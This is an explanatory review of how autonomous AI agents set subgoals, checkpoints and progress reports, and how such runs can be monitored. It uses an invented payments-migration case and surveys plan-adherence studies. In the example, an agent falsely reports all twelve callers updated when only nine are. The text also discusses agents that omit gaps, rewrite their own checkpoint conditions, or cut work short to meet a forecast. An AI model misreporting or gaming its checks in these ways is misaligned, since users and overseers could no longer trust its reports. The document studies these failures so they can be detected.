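# Self-set subgoals and checkpoints in autonomous AI agents, and how to monitor them

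## What self-set subgoals, checkpoints and progress reports are

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, with little or no human input between them. When a task takes hours, the agent commonly splits it into intermediate goals, estimates how long each will take, and reports its progress to the user. Self-set subgoals are the intermediate goals that the agent chose itself. A checkpoint is a point in the run when a stated condition should hold and someone can check whether it does. A progress report is the agent's statement to the user of what it has done and what is left. Few users read the hours of commands and file edits behind a finished job, so the plan and the reports are often all they see of it. Researchers have found that such reports are often false.

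### How an agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent only reads and writes text. The text is split into tokens, chunks about as long as a short word, and the model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Software called the harness turns the model's text into actions. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes the harness as a loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to wherever they have to run. A tool call is a request for one action, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the run meets a stopping rule, such as a cap on tokens. An agent may also start a subagent, a second agent with its own context window,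 give it part of the job and read its report.

The transcript is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and tool result. On long jobs, it outgrows the context window. A common remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes what is in its window and continues from the summary. The older messages then survive only if the harness stored them elsewhere, which is why Anthropic keeps the log of a run outside the window, where the model can look things up again. A progress report written in the sixth hour may therefore be based on a summary the agent made in the third, and a mistake in that summary will pass into the report unless the agent checks the log or the files.

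The harness and the model also affect each other's behaviour. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating both together. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, so engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't stop early in the same harness, so the resets were no longer needed. Findings about how agents plan and report can become outdated in the same way, and they apply primarily to the model and harness tested.

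### How long a task agents can finish

Subgoals and reports matter more as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks agents can complete with what it calls the time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly by timing them. It also has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each human duration. The 50% time horizon is the duration at which that chance is 50%. METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a summary from the news site The Information, which says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working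 week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The week describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The uncertainty is large. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours on METR's earlier set of tasks. In the new set, most of the human times are estimates, according to Faisal, and few of the tasks call for judgment. One that does asked models to design an AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The doublings also differ in difficulty.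 Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The numbers are lower on real work. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the company's agents succeed on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the shares were 23% and 13%, though OpenAI cautions that its staff may since have changed which tasks they hand over. Tasks have to be far shorter for agents to succeed more reliably. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam, puts the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time at about nine minutes inside Google and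 sixteen inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. So an agent given half a day's work at OpenAI still fails more often than it succeeds, and the user will probably first learn the result from the agent's own report.

### An example: moving a payments service

An invented case will make the terms concrete. A company runs a payments service, a program that charges customers' cards. Twelve other programs send requests to it, among them the web shop, the refunds desk and the subscription system; programmers call these its callers. The service and its callers all depend on an old library (a package of ready-made code), and the company wants to replace it with a new one that works differently. One evening a user asks an agent to make the move. The agent writes down six subgoals:

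1. Find the twelve callers in the company's code.
2. Rewrite the payments service to use the new library.
3. Update all twelve callers. Estimated time: one hour.
4. Run the full set of tests.
5. Remove the old library.
6. Write a summary of the changes.

Fifty-five minutes after starting on the callers, the agent tells the user that they all now use the new library, then moves on to the tests. The transcript contains edits to nine callers.

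"Update all twelve callers" is a self-set subgoal because the user asked for the move and left the steps to the agent. If the user or the harness had supplied the steps, they would still be subgoals, but not self-set ones. A subgoal is different from a tool call, though the two are easy to confuse. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate websites, where an action is a click, some typing or a scroll, and a subgoal is a milestone that may be many actions away. Updating the callers might take two hundred tool calls, and the subgoal can still be unmet even if every file opens and every command runs. This happens often. In nearly half the runs that Wang and colleagues examined with an off-the-shelf Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent got stuck partway through the task.

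Together, the six items form the agent's plan, an ordered list of subgoals that sometimes includes estimates. The plan is text in the context window, and unless the harness enforces it, nothing executes it line by line like a computer program. The model chooses each next action afresh, with the plan in its context or, if compaction has dropped it, without it.

In machine learning, a checkpoint is normally a copy of a model saved partway through its training, but in an agent's run it is a kind of subgoal. Wang and colleagues call subgoals "intermediate checkpoints", though a subgoal only becomes a checkpoint once it has a condition that someone can test. For the callers, the condition might be that a search through all twelve programs finds no mention of the old library. "Get familiar with the code" is also a sensible subgoal, but it would be hard to tell when an agent had reached it. An evaluator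 is a model or program, separate from the one doing the work, that judges whether the work meets a condition. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether a smaller model had reached its subgoals.

An agent that can rewrite its own conditions can pass any checkpoint. For example, it could change "all twelve callers" to "the main callers" halfway through the work and pass with only nine done. A committed checkpoint prevents this because someone fixes the condition before the work starts, and the agent cannot change it alone. The user could put the search command in a file that the agent has permission to read but not edit, and some harnesses impose their own checkpoints. A committed condition can still be a poor one. A search for the old library's name would miss a caller that reaches the library through another program.

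The "one hour" beside the third subgoal is a forecast, which turns out right or wrong depending on when the twelfth caller is ready. A promise is a commitment that whoever made it can keep or break. The agent made none, although a user who has arranged the evening around that hour may well think it did. A deadline is a time by which a condition should hold, and somebody has to set it. A time limit in the harness stops the run at a given minute, whatever state the work is in. If an agent treats its own forecast as a deadline, it may cut the work short to finish on time, which makes the forecast look better than it was. An estimate of success, time or cost is optimistic if it is more favourable than the outcome, whether or not it was sincere.

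Forecasts of success are harder to judge than forecasts of time, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts, which has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of passing three in a row. If such an agent forecast a 75% chance of success and then failed, its forecast would still have been correct. It takes many runs to check whether a forecast like this is accurate.

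The message about the callers is a progress report, and the part of it that declares a subgoal finished is a completion claim. Such a claim doesn't establish that the subgoal is finished. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The model writes the progress report and chooses what to include, whereas the transcript containing it is the harness's record of everything, including failed commands.

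The transcript shows edits to nine callers, so the claim about all twelve is an overclaim. An overclaim is a statement of work done that the agent's own transcript contradicts, whatever the agent intended. If the agent had instead written that the web shop, the refunds desk and seven other callers were ready, without mentioning the other three, each statement would be true but the report would contain an omission. An omission is a gap in the work that the agent neither mentions nor explicitly denies. A monitor is a person, program or model that watches a run and can raise an alert or stop it. Here, a monitor with access to the transcript could have counted the edited callers before the agent went on to the tests.

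### Four questions about one run

In the morning the user finds three callers broken and concludes that the agent did a bad job. That conclusion combines four separate questions, each of which needs different evidence.

- Was the plan good? This depends on whether carrying out all six subgoals would have moved the service safely. The plan has a weak spot, since the tests come before the removal of the old library. As long as the old library is still there, a caller that nobody has touched may go on working, and the tests can pass with three callers unfinished.
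- Was it followed? Here the evidence is the transcript, set against the list. The agent took its subgoals in order but left the third before completing it.
- Was the forecast right? To answer this one needs a clock and a test of the condition. The agent spent fifty-five minutes on the callers, yet the twelfth was not ready when the hour was up, so the forecast was wrong.
- Was the report true? The user has to compare it with the code, where nine callers use the new library and three do not.

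Almost any combination of answers is possible. An agent can follow a poor plan exactly and report on it honestly, or drop a plan for good reasons and then describe the result wrongly. If this agent had written "nine of twelve, the other three will need another hour", its plan and original forecast would have been no better, but the user would have known that three of the twelve were unfinished.

A false report can also distort the evidence on the other points. Anyone who believes the agent's report that it updated twelve callers in fifty-five minutes will conclude that it followed its plan and that its forecast was almost perfect. Researchers make the same mistake if they compare forecasts with the time at which an agent says it finished, because an agent that stops early and claims success will score as a good forecaster. They should use the time at which the condition was actually met,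 which they can establish only by checking the work itself.

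## When splitting a task into subgoals makes success more likely

Splitting a task into subgoals makes success more likely when something checks each piece and the agent can redo the pieces that fail. Without both, splitting the task doesn't change the odds. Simple arithmetic shows why, and it also helps in interpreting the experiments, since most of them add checks, votes or extra training along with subgoals.

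### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task takes n steps, all of which must be right, and the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will succeed at a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and at a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

Dividing the 100 steps into ten subgoals of ten steps doesn't change the agent's 37% chance of success. The agent completes each subgoal with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and all ten with probability (0.99¹⁰)¹⁰, which equals 0.99¹⁰⁰.

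If a check after every step catches 90% of errors, never rejects good work, and gives the agent one retry, a step can succeed in two ways. The first attempt can be right (0.99), or it can fail, the check can catch the error, and the retry can succeed (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.009). The chance of success is then about 0.9989 per step, and about 90% over 100 steps. Without the retry, the check would still be useful for alerting the user to a failed run, but success would stay at 37%.

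The size of the pieces decides how much a check and a retry can achieve. Here are the results for the same agent and the same check at different spacings:

| Checks, each with one retry | Chance that all 100 steps are right | Steps carried out on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100 |
| One, at the end | 57% | 157 |
| After every 10 steps | 84% | 109 |
| After every step | 90% | 101 |

When each small piece is checked, a retry is short and usually works, whereas a single check at the end means that a retry repeats all 100 steps and is as likely to fail as the first attempt. The table slightly overstates the benefit of frequent checking because it leaves out the effort that checks take and is based on the assumption that they work equally well on pieces of any size.

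*Beyond the Leaderboard*, a 2026 synthesis of research on agent failures, suggests that long runs do badly partly because most agents have little ability to notice an early error and undo it. Newer models make fewer errors per step but still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes that play out in stages. On one group of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage scenes was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The score dropped much less when the same model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, so the harness accounts for part of the decline.

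### When errors depend on one another

Steps in a real task aren't independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the chance of success. Suppose half of an agent's runs go smoothly, with 99.9% of steps right, while the other half start from a misunderstanding and get only 98.1% right. The average is still 99%. But about 90% of the smooth runs and 15% of the others get through 100 steps without an error. That makes 53% overall, compared with 37% if every step had an independent 99% chance of being right, because the errors are concentrated in half of the runs.

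A long run is more likely to fail if the error rate climbs along the way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes an effect called self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones. The models were given the simple task of looking up numbers in a dictionary and keeping a running total. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which builds on that work, larger models showed the effect too, but it disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering. Prompting a model to verify its own answers did not fully eliminate the effect. Sinha and colleagues got better results by showing the model only its most recent turns, but that works only if the task needs nothing from the earlier ones.

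Extra text in an agent's context can cause errors even when the text itself contains no mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, models kept a written count as they worked, and inserting blocks of text into the context damaged the count far more than it damaged the work on each item. An agent similarly affected might update every caller correctly and still lose track of how many it had updated.

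Self-conditioning after an error can reduce the chance of success only if the agent could still recover, because otherwise the task has already failed. It does the most harm in retries, since an agent that can still see its failed attempt may well repeat it. If retries in the example above worked only half the time, success over 100 steps would drop from 90% to about 58%.

### A million steps without an error

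MAKER, a system released in November 2025, takes splitting and checking to an extreme. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. Leading models working alone had managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

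MAKER first cuts the task into the smallest possible subtasks, here single moves. A fresh call to the model handles each move. Its input is the rules, the previous move, the position of the disks and the strategy to follow. The model returns a move and the resulting position, and the next call starts from there. The input leaves out the rest of the history, so old mistakes and reasoning can't pile up in the context.

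For each move, MAKER then collects answers from the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Meyerson and colleagues work out the odds for the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. This is an old problem from gambling, where two players bet until one of them is k ahead. If p is the chance that a single vote is right, and p is above one half, the right answer wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). For a task of s steps, cut into subtasks of m steps each, the chance that everything is right is:

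P = [1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k]^(−s/m)

MAKER sets m to 1, making each step its own subtask. For the 100-step task with a per-step success rate p of 0.99, requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance of success from 37% to 99%. For a million steps, a lead of three votes gives about 34% and a lead of four about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method can handle very long tasks.

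Splitting the task into small pieces lowers its cost. Two samples of a single move will usually agree, but two samples of a thousand moves will almost never match from start to finish, so the system would have to keep sampling. With p at 0.99, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would make the job more than 10,000 times as expensive.

Finally, MAKER treats answers that are too long or in the wrong format as suspect and discards them before voting. When answers ran past about 700 tokens, the error rate jumped from around one in a thousand to around one in ten, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. Discarding these answers barely changed the average error rate, since they were rare. The more important effect was to reduce the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, because shared errors like these make voting fail.

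MAKER made every move correctly with gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. It accepted an answer once that answer led by three votes. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that move, the model misread the list of disks on one peg and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. If that misreading had been more common than the correct answer, more votes would have confirmed the wrong move.

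The puzzle is close to an ideal case for splitting a task into subgoals. Its decomposition was known in advance, and the prompt contained the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone. The only remaining work was to apply this rule a million times. The moves are also about equally hard, a short list describes the whole position, and each move has exactly one right answer, so a program can count identical votes. Hardly any of this holds for the payments service. Two correct edits to the same caller may look different, and the agent does not start with a list of the edits it will need.

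Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and report a small experiment without it. Agents split a multiplication into two simpler problems, split those again, and voted on each proposed split as well as on the answers. With enough votes, they solved every five-digit multiplication and reached the 95% target on six-digit ones. This is closer to self-set subgoals, though a model has probably seen many examples of the standard ways to break up a multiplication.

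### Task length in a larger experiment

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) measured how task length affects success on more ordinary work. It tested ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. The models succeeded 76.3% of the time on average on tasks that take a person up to five minutes. Their success rate fell to 59.8% for tasks of up to half an hour and 50.5% for tasks of up to two hours, then levelled off at 52.1% for longer ones.

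The effect of task length depended heavily on the type of work. With partial credit for finished subtasks, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Document tasks that take a person most of an hour may need just four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. This fits the arithmetic, which depends on the number of steps rather than the hours a task takes.

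Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster than it would if steps failed independently, and they cite two models for which it does, but the results in their own table are mixed. If, as they assume, tasks of half an hour to two hours have about four times as many steps as the shortest ones, eight of the ten models did better on these tasks than independent failures would predict. DeepSeek V3, for instance, succeeded 85% of the time, compared with a predicted rate of about 74%. The data clearly show that longer tasks fail more often, but they don't establish that one error makes another more likely.

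In half of the experiment, Khanal and colleagues tested a memory scaffold, an addition to the harness that let the agent write notes to itself and inserted them into its instructions on every turn. The notes never helped on tasks over half an hour. Khanal and colleagues count six models as worse off with the notes and four as unaffected, but two of the six lost only 0.03 points of partial credit, the same as DeepSeek V3, which they count as unaffected. The largest loss was 0.14, for Kimi K2.5. Writing notes takes up steps, and the growing notes take up context. A list of subgoals may do the same, since the agent also has to write, keep and reread it, but the experiment did not test such lists.

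Khanal and colleagues nevertheless call task decomposition "the highest-leverage reliability intervention". They inferred this from the decay curve and did not test it, since no condition in the experiment split a long task into short ones and restarted the agent at each boundary. They reason that an agent working in short segments could reach its success rate on short tasks, which for DeepSeek V3 would mean 92.9% instead of 79.8% on the longest tasks. But 92.9% is the chance of completing one segment, and the task needs all of them. With just four segments and no checks, DeepSeek V3 would succeed 0.929⁴ of the time, or about 74%, which is lower than its rate without splitting. Decomposition might still help if each segment ended in a check and a retry, or if a fresh context made the agent more accurate, but neither benefit can be inferred from the decay curve.

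### Milestones for web agents

Wang and colleagues directly tested subgoals on agents that operate websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the milestones for each task from the user's request and the current page, and its prompt includes a couple of worked examples for each type of site. For example, "Open the first item on my GitLab to-do list" becomes four milestones: log in, go to the list, read it, and open the first item.

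Milestones have two separate uses in this work. The first is as a checklist while the agent runs. At every step, Gemini reviews its past actions and screenshots to determine which milestones it has reached, whether it has completed the current one, and what should come next. If a milestone is incomplete, the agent plans its next actions to reach it. On 165 test tasks, this raised the success rate from 23.0% to 32.1%, or from 38 tasks to 53. Success rates rose on most sites, including from 30% to 50% on GitLab, but on Reddit the agent solved one task fewer than before.

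In the second, milestones shape the training of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. Ordinarily such a model earns a reward only if the whole task succeeds, so it learns little about which of its actions helped. Wang and colleagues therefore trained an additional model, the potential critic, to estimate how far along a run is on a scale from 0 to 1. Its training labels come from the milestones. In a successful run with three of them, the label climbs steadily to one third by the time the agent reaches the first, to two thirds at the second, and to 1 at the end of the run. During training, Gemma receives the usual reward for success plus a bonus proportional to the rise in estimated progress at each step:

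r′ = r + α [P(next state) − P(current state)]

where r is the usual reward, P the critic's estimate and α a weight. Gemma reached 43.0% with this method. The paper's abstract compares that with 6.4%, the score of the model before any training on web tasks. A fairer starting point is the 30.9% it scored after learning from demonstrations. Further training without the milestone bonus brought it to about 35%, so the milestones themselves account for roughly eight points.

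Both methods combine splitting with a check and a chance to correct course, or with denser rewards, so the gains are not evidence that splitting alone helps. The agents also got stuck less often but ended more runs on a wrong answer. With the checklist, Gemini's share of runs ending this way rose from 9.5% to 12.0%. The trained Gemma ended about 31% of its runs this way, partly because training had rewarded it for finishing.

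Wang and colleagues checked how well the milestones tracked success in runs by the trained Gemma. The share of milestones reached was a good guide. A randomly chosen successful run had a higher share than a randomly chosen failed run about 84% of the time (counting ties as half). Requiring every milestone was a less reliable test, since about a fifth of the runs that reached them all still failed, and about 40% of the successful runs had skipped at least one. A monitor could use such a list to spot runs in trouble, but reaching every milestone doesn't prove that the task is done.

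### What splitting costs

Splitting a job among several agents can lose information when they report back. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, by Rong He (2026), estimates from the logs of research agents that each extra layer of agents loses about 45% of the findings from below it. About one in sixteen briefs also misdirects the subagent. The benefit is that a mistake confined to a subagent's context is discarded with that context, instead of remaining for the rest of the run as it would in the main agent's context. The 45% is probably too high, because it is based on how often an agent mentioned a search result in its next turn, and some of the unmentioned results may have been useless. In the logs, agents tended to delegate at the start of a job and did not delegate more as their context filled up, although a full context is the usual reason for splitting the work.

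A wrong decomposition is harder to repair because each subgoal builds on the ones before it. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes how an early failure in a fixed sequence of subtasks affects everything that depends on it, and points to replanning during the run as a remedy. Models may also leave out a necessary subtask or add irrelevant ones, according to the survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025).

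Checks on the subgoals won't catch this kind of error. The agent in the payments example planned to run its tests before it removed the old library, so it could pass every check and still leave the company with a broken service. If an agent's plans are sound 80% of the time and a flawed plan always fails, even perfect checks at every step can't raise its success rate above 80%. The 90% from the table would fall to 72%.

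Most of these studies are therefore weaker evidence about self-set subgoals than their results might suggest. In MAKER's main experiment, people supplied both the steps and the strategy. Gemma learned from milestones that a larger model had written. Gemini with its checklist came closest to an agent setting its own subgoals, since the same model wrote the milestones, did the work and ticked them off. But Wang and colleagues had picked the worked examples in the prompt and revised the prompt until the milestones predicted success well. An agent that writes its own list for an unfamiliar job doesn't have that help, and it still has to follow the list.

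## Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

A run can depart from its plan because the plan was bad, because the agent neglected a good one, or because the agent changed it for a good reason. In the payments example, the plan was flawed because it put the tests before the removal of the old library, and the agent neglected part of it when it moved on from the third subgoal with only nine of twelve callers done. If the agent had discovered that the new library cannot issue refunds, it would have been right to keep the old library for the refunds desk and drop the fifth subgoal. Counting completed subgoals would not distinguish this agent from one that forgot to remove the library. The transcript usually shows the difference, because a justified change follows a tool result that made the old plan unworkable.

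Users complain far more often about agents departing from plans than about the plans themselves. In 763 (11.5%) of the user-reported failures categorized in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), the agent strayed from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. In 117 (1.8%) the plan itself was flawed, for instance needlessly complicated, and in 35 (0.5%) the agent failed to adapt when circumstances changed. These figures may understate the number of bad plans, since users who have approved a plan tend to blame the execution when something goes wrong.

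### How often agents keep to their own order

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested agents on plans of their own making. They used three fairly small models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on four sets of tasks. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, Mind2Web and WebArena have the agent operate websites, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in public software projects. Each model worked under three conditions:

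- **No plan.** The agent runs in the ordinary loop of tool calls and reasons before each action, a design called ReAct.
- **A declared plan, not enforced.** The model chooses a type of plan and writes one. The same loop then runs with the plan in its context.
- **A declared plan, enforced.** The model chooses a type of plan, and the harness passes the task to an executor, a piece of software built for that type, which controls the order of the work.

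The model could choose from four types of plan. A predefined plan stays fixed once the work starts, while a sequential plan may change after every step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and divides those again. A search plan is a set of alternatives. The harness tries each from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best run.

For the runs without enforcement, a program removed anything in each plan that was not an action, then checked the transcript to see whether the agent took every remaining step in the declared order. The agent could take extra actions in between, but a single missing or misplaced step meant that it had not followed its plan. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent followed its plan, as a range across the three models.

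| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the four sets, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench Verified. Plans on WebArena average between five and seven steps in the paper's table, no shorter than on the other sets, although Oota and colleagues attribute the better results on WebArena to short plans of three or four steps.

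Long plans fail this test more often partly because they have more steps to get wrong. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete 37% of plans with 4.5 steps and 23% of plans with 6.5. On Mind2Web, the same calculation, based on three models' results for plans of four or five steps, predicts that they would carry out 26%, 19% and 13% of plans with six or seven. The actual figures were 31%, 18% and 13%. The predictions for SWE-bench Verified are about as close. The exception is ALFWorld, where two of the models did much worse than predicted. Gemma fell from 50% to 5%, while a constant chance per step would have given 36%. On the other benchmarks, there is little sign that agents are less likely to carry out each step when the plan is long.

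Some of the departures were also justified. In ALFWorld the agent doesn't know where anything is until it looks, so a plan to take the mug from the countertop has to change if the mug is somewhere else. Most of the plans DeepSeek wrote for these tasks were sequential, and sequential plans are meant to let later steps change. The program still counted any run in which the agent dropped or reordered a step as a failure. The share of runs with an unjustified departure must therefore be smaller than the table suggests, though nobody has measured by how much.

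Even people find it hard to judge whether an agent kept its plan. Two annotators read 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. None of the three reliably judges a single run.

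### Where the gains in success came from

Oota and colleagues report that executors matched to the type of plan raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The agent did not choose the plans behind the two higher figures. They belong to whichever of the four types scored best, imposed on every task. The full results for DeepSeek, in percent, are more mixed:

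| Condition | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 |
| Declared plan, not enforced | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 |
| Enforced, type chosen by the agent | 72.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 |
| Predefined for every task | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Sequential for every task | 63.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
| Hierarchical for every task | 84.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 |
| Search for every task | 91.8 | 40.0 | 58.0 |
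| Three runs without a plan, judge picks one | 52.6 | 41.0 | 45.2 |

Writing a plan and leaving it in the context made little difference to DeepSeek, and on Mind2Web all three models did slightly worse with a plan than without. Letting the agent choose the type and then enforcing it helped a good deal on ALFWorld, but the agents were not matching types to tasks. Randomly shuffling each model's choices among the tasks would have left its expected success rate about the same.

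The predefined executor comes closest to making an agent follow its plan as written, because it gives the agent a fixed list of steps one at a time. With it, DeepSeek's score rose by about eight points on ALFWorld and one on SWE-bench Verified, but fell by ten on WebArena. Gemma's score rose much more, from 15% to 52% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 25% on SWE-bench Verified. Receiving one step at a time may therefore help a weaker model that handles the whole task poorly when given it all at once.

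The plans are also only loosely enforced. In the prompts that Oota and colleagues print for ALFWorld and SWE-bench Verified, the subtask is labeled a "hint" for every executor except the sequential one, with an instruction to ignore it if the task needs something else. The paper treats the declared order as kept by design because the harness hands out the subtasks in that order, but the model may do something different when it receives them. Hierarchical plans were DeepSeek's most successful type on SWE-bench Verified, yet it completed only about 2 of the 14 planned items per task, so it is hard to credit that success to carrying out the plan.

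Search tried about 3.3 alternatives per task on ALFWorld, and these extra attempts explain part of its gain. When the same judge chose among three runs without a plan, the success rate was 52.6%, and a judge that always chose correctly would have reached 60%. Extra attempts of that kind therefore account for at most 16 of the 48 percentage points between no plan and search. Some of the rest may come from variety, since the search prompt requires plans that really differ, for example in where to look for an object. The paper has no control that gave the ordinary loop several different plans, so its results don't show how much variety contributed.

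Hierarchical plans reached 84% on ALFWorld in a single attempt, which shows that the executor's control flow (the rules for what runs when, and with what input) can matter a great deal, although this executor also made more model calls. On SWE-bench Verified, the gains were small. Three unplanned runs and a judge did slightly better than search and raised Qwen's success rate from 18% to 30%, close to the 33% it reached with its best type of plan. The harness may also have limited the gains by blocking agents from running tests, which left the executors with little evidence to distinguish finished work from faulty work.

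### Measuring compliance with a given plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied plans that people had written for the agent. It analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for fixing bugs, with four older models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small). The harness's standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: navigate (find and read the relevant code), reproduce (write a test that fails because of the bug), patch (edit the code) and validate (test the patch).

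A program labelled each action in the transcript with its phase. This is an easier judgment than whether a whole plan was kept, and the program agreed almost perfectly with two researchers who labelled 320 actions by hand. Liu and colleagues then computed three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Phase compliance** is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once.
- **Order compliance** depends on when each phase first occurs. List those step numbers in the order of the plan, find the longest series of increasing numbers that remains after crossing some out, and divide its length by the number of phases in the plan.
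- **Phase fidelity** is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the transcript together. It falls when the agent does a kind of work that the plan doesn't include.

Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product.

In one of their examples, the agent starts to reproduce the bug at step 1, navigates from step 5, patches at step 8 and validates at step 10. The plan puts navigation before reproduction, so the phases first occur, in plan order, at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. At most three of these numbers are in increasing order (1, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. Phase compliance is 1 because all four phases occur. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, fidelity is also 1, and overall compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91. Skipping a phase lowers the score more than doing it late.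 An agent that only navigates and patches would score 0.5 on both phases and order, and 0.63 overall.

A phase counts as soon as it contains one action. If the six subgoals of the payments plan were the phases, that run would get a perfect score despite the three unfinished callers, because the agent started all six subgoals in order and did nothing else.

### Removing, changing and repeating the plan

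The four models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs. DeepSeek-V3 rarely added steps but often skipped phases or did them out of order. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

Successful runs followed the plan more closely than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. The difference for DeepSeek-V3 was too small to be meaningful. For GPT-5 mini, failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely, apparently because that model was more compliant on hard bugs. These correlations can't establish that following a plan helps, but Liu and colleagues also varied the plan, for a total of eight settings.

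All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. The loss was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which went through much of the standard sequence anyway, and larger for the two DeepSeek models. But even after the researchers allowed for random variation between runs, each model fixed between 4 and 16 bugs only when it had no plan. On these bugs, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept patching the code to pass it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and patched the code correctly, though it may have remembered the solution from its training data.

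Liu and colleagues made the agent's plan worse by deleting its reproduction or validation phase, and they conclude that a poor plan does more harm than none. GPT-5 mini performed much worse without validation, which it normally used to catch and repair its own bad patches. DeepSeek-V3's performance fell only slightly because it tended to skip validation anyway. The conclusion rests partly on DeepSeek-R1, whose results are hard to interpret. On 349 of the 497 bugs, the plan without reproduction led that model to write its tool calls in the wrong format until the run ended, so these results reflect its formatting more than its planning.

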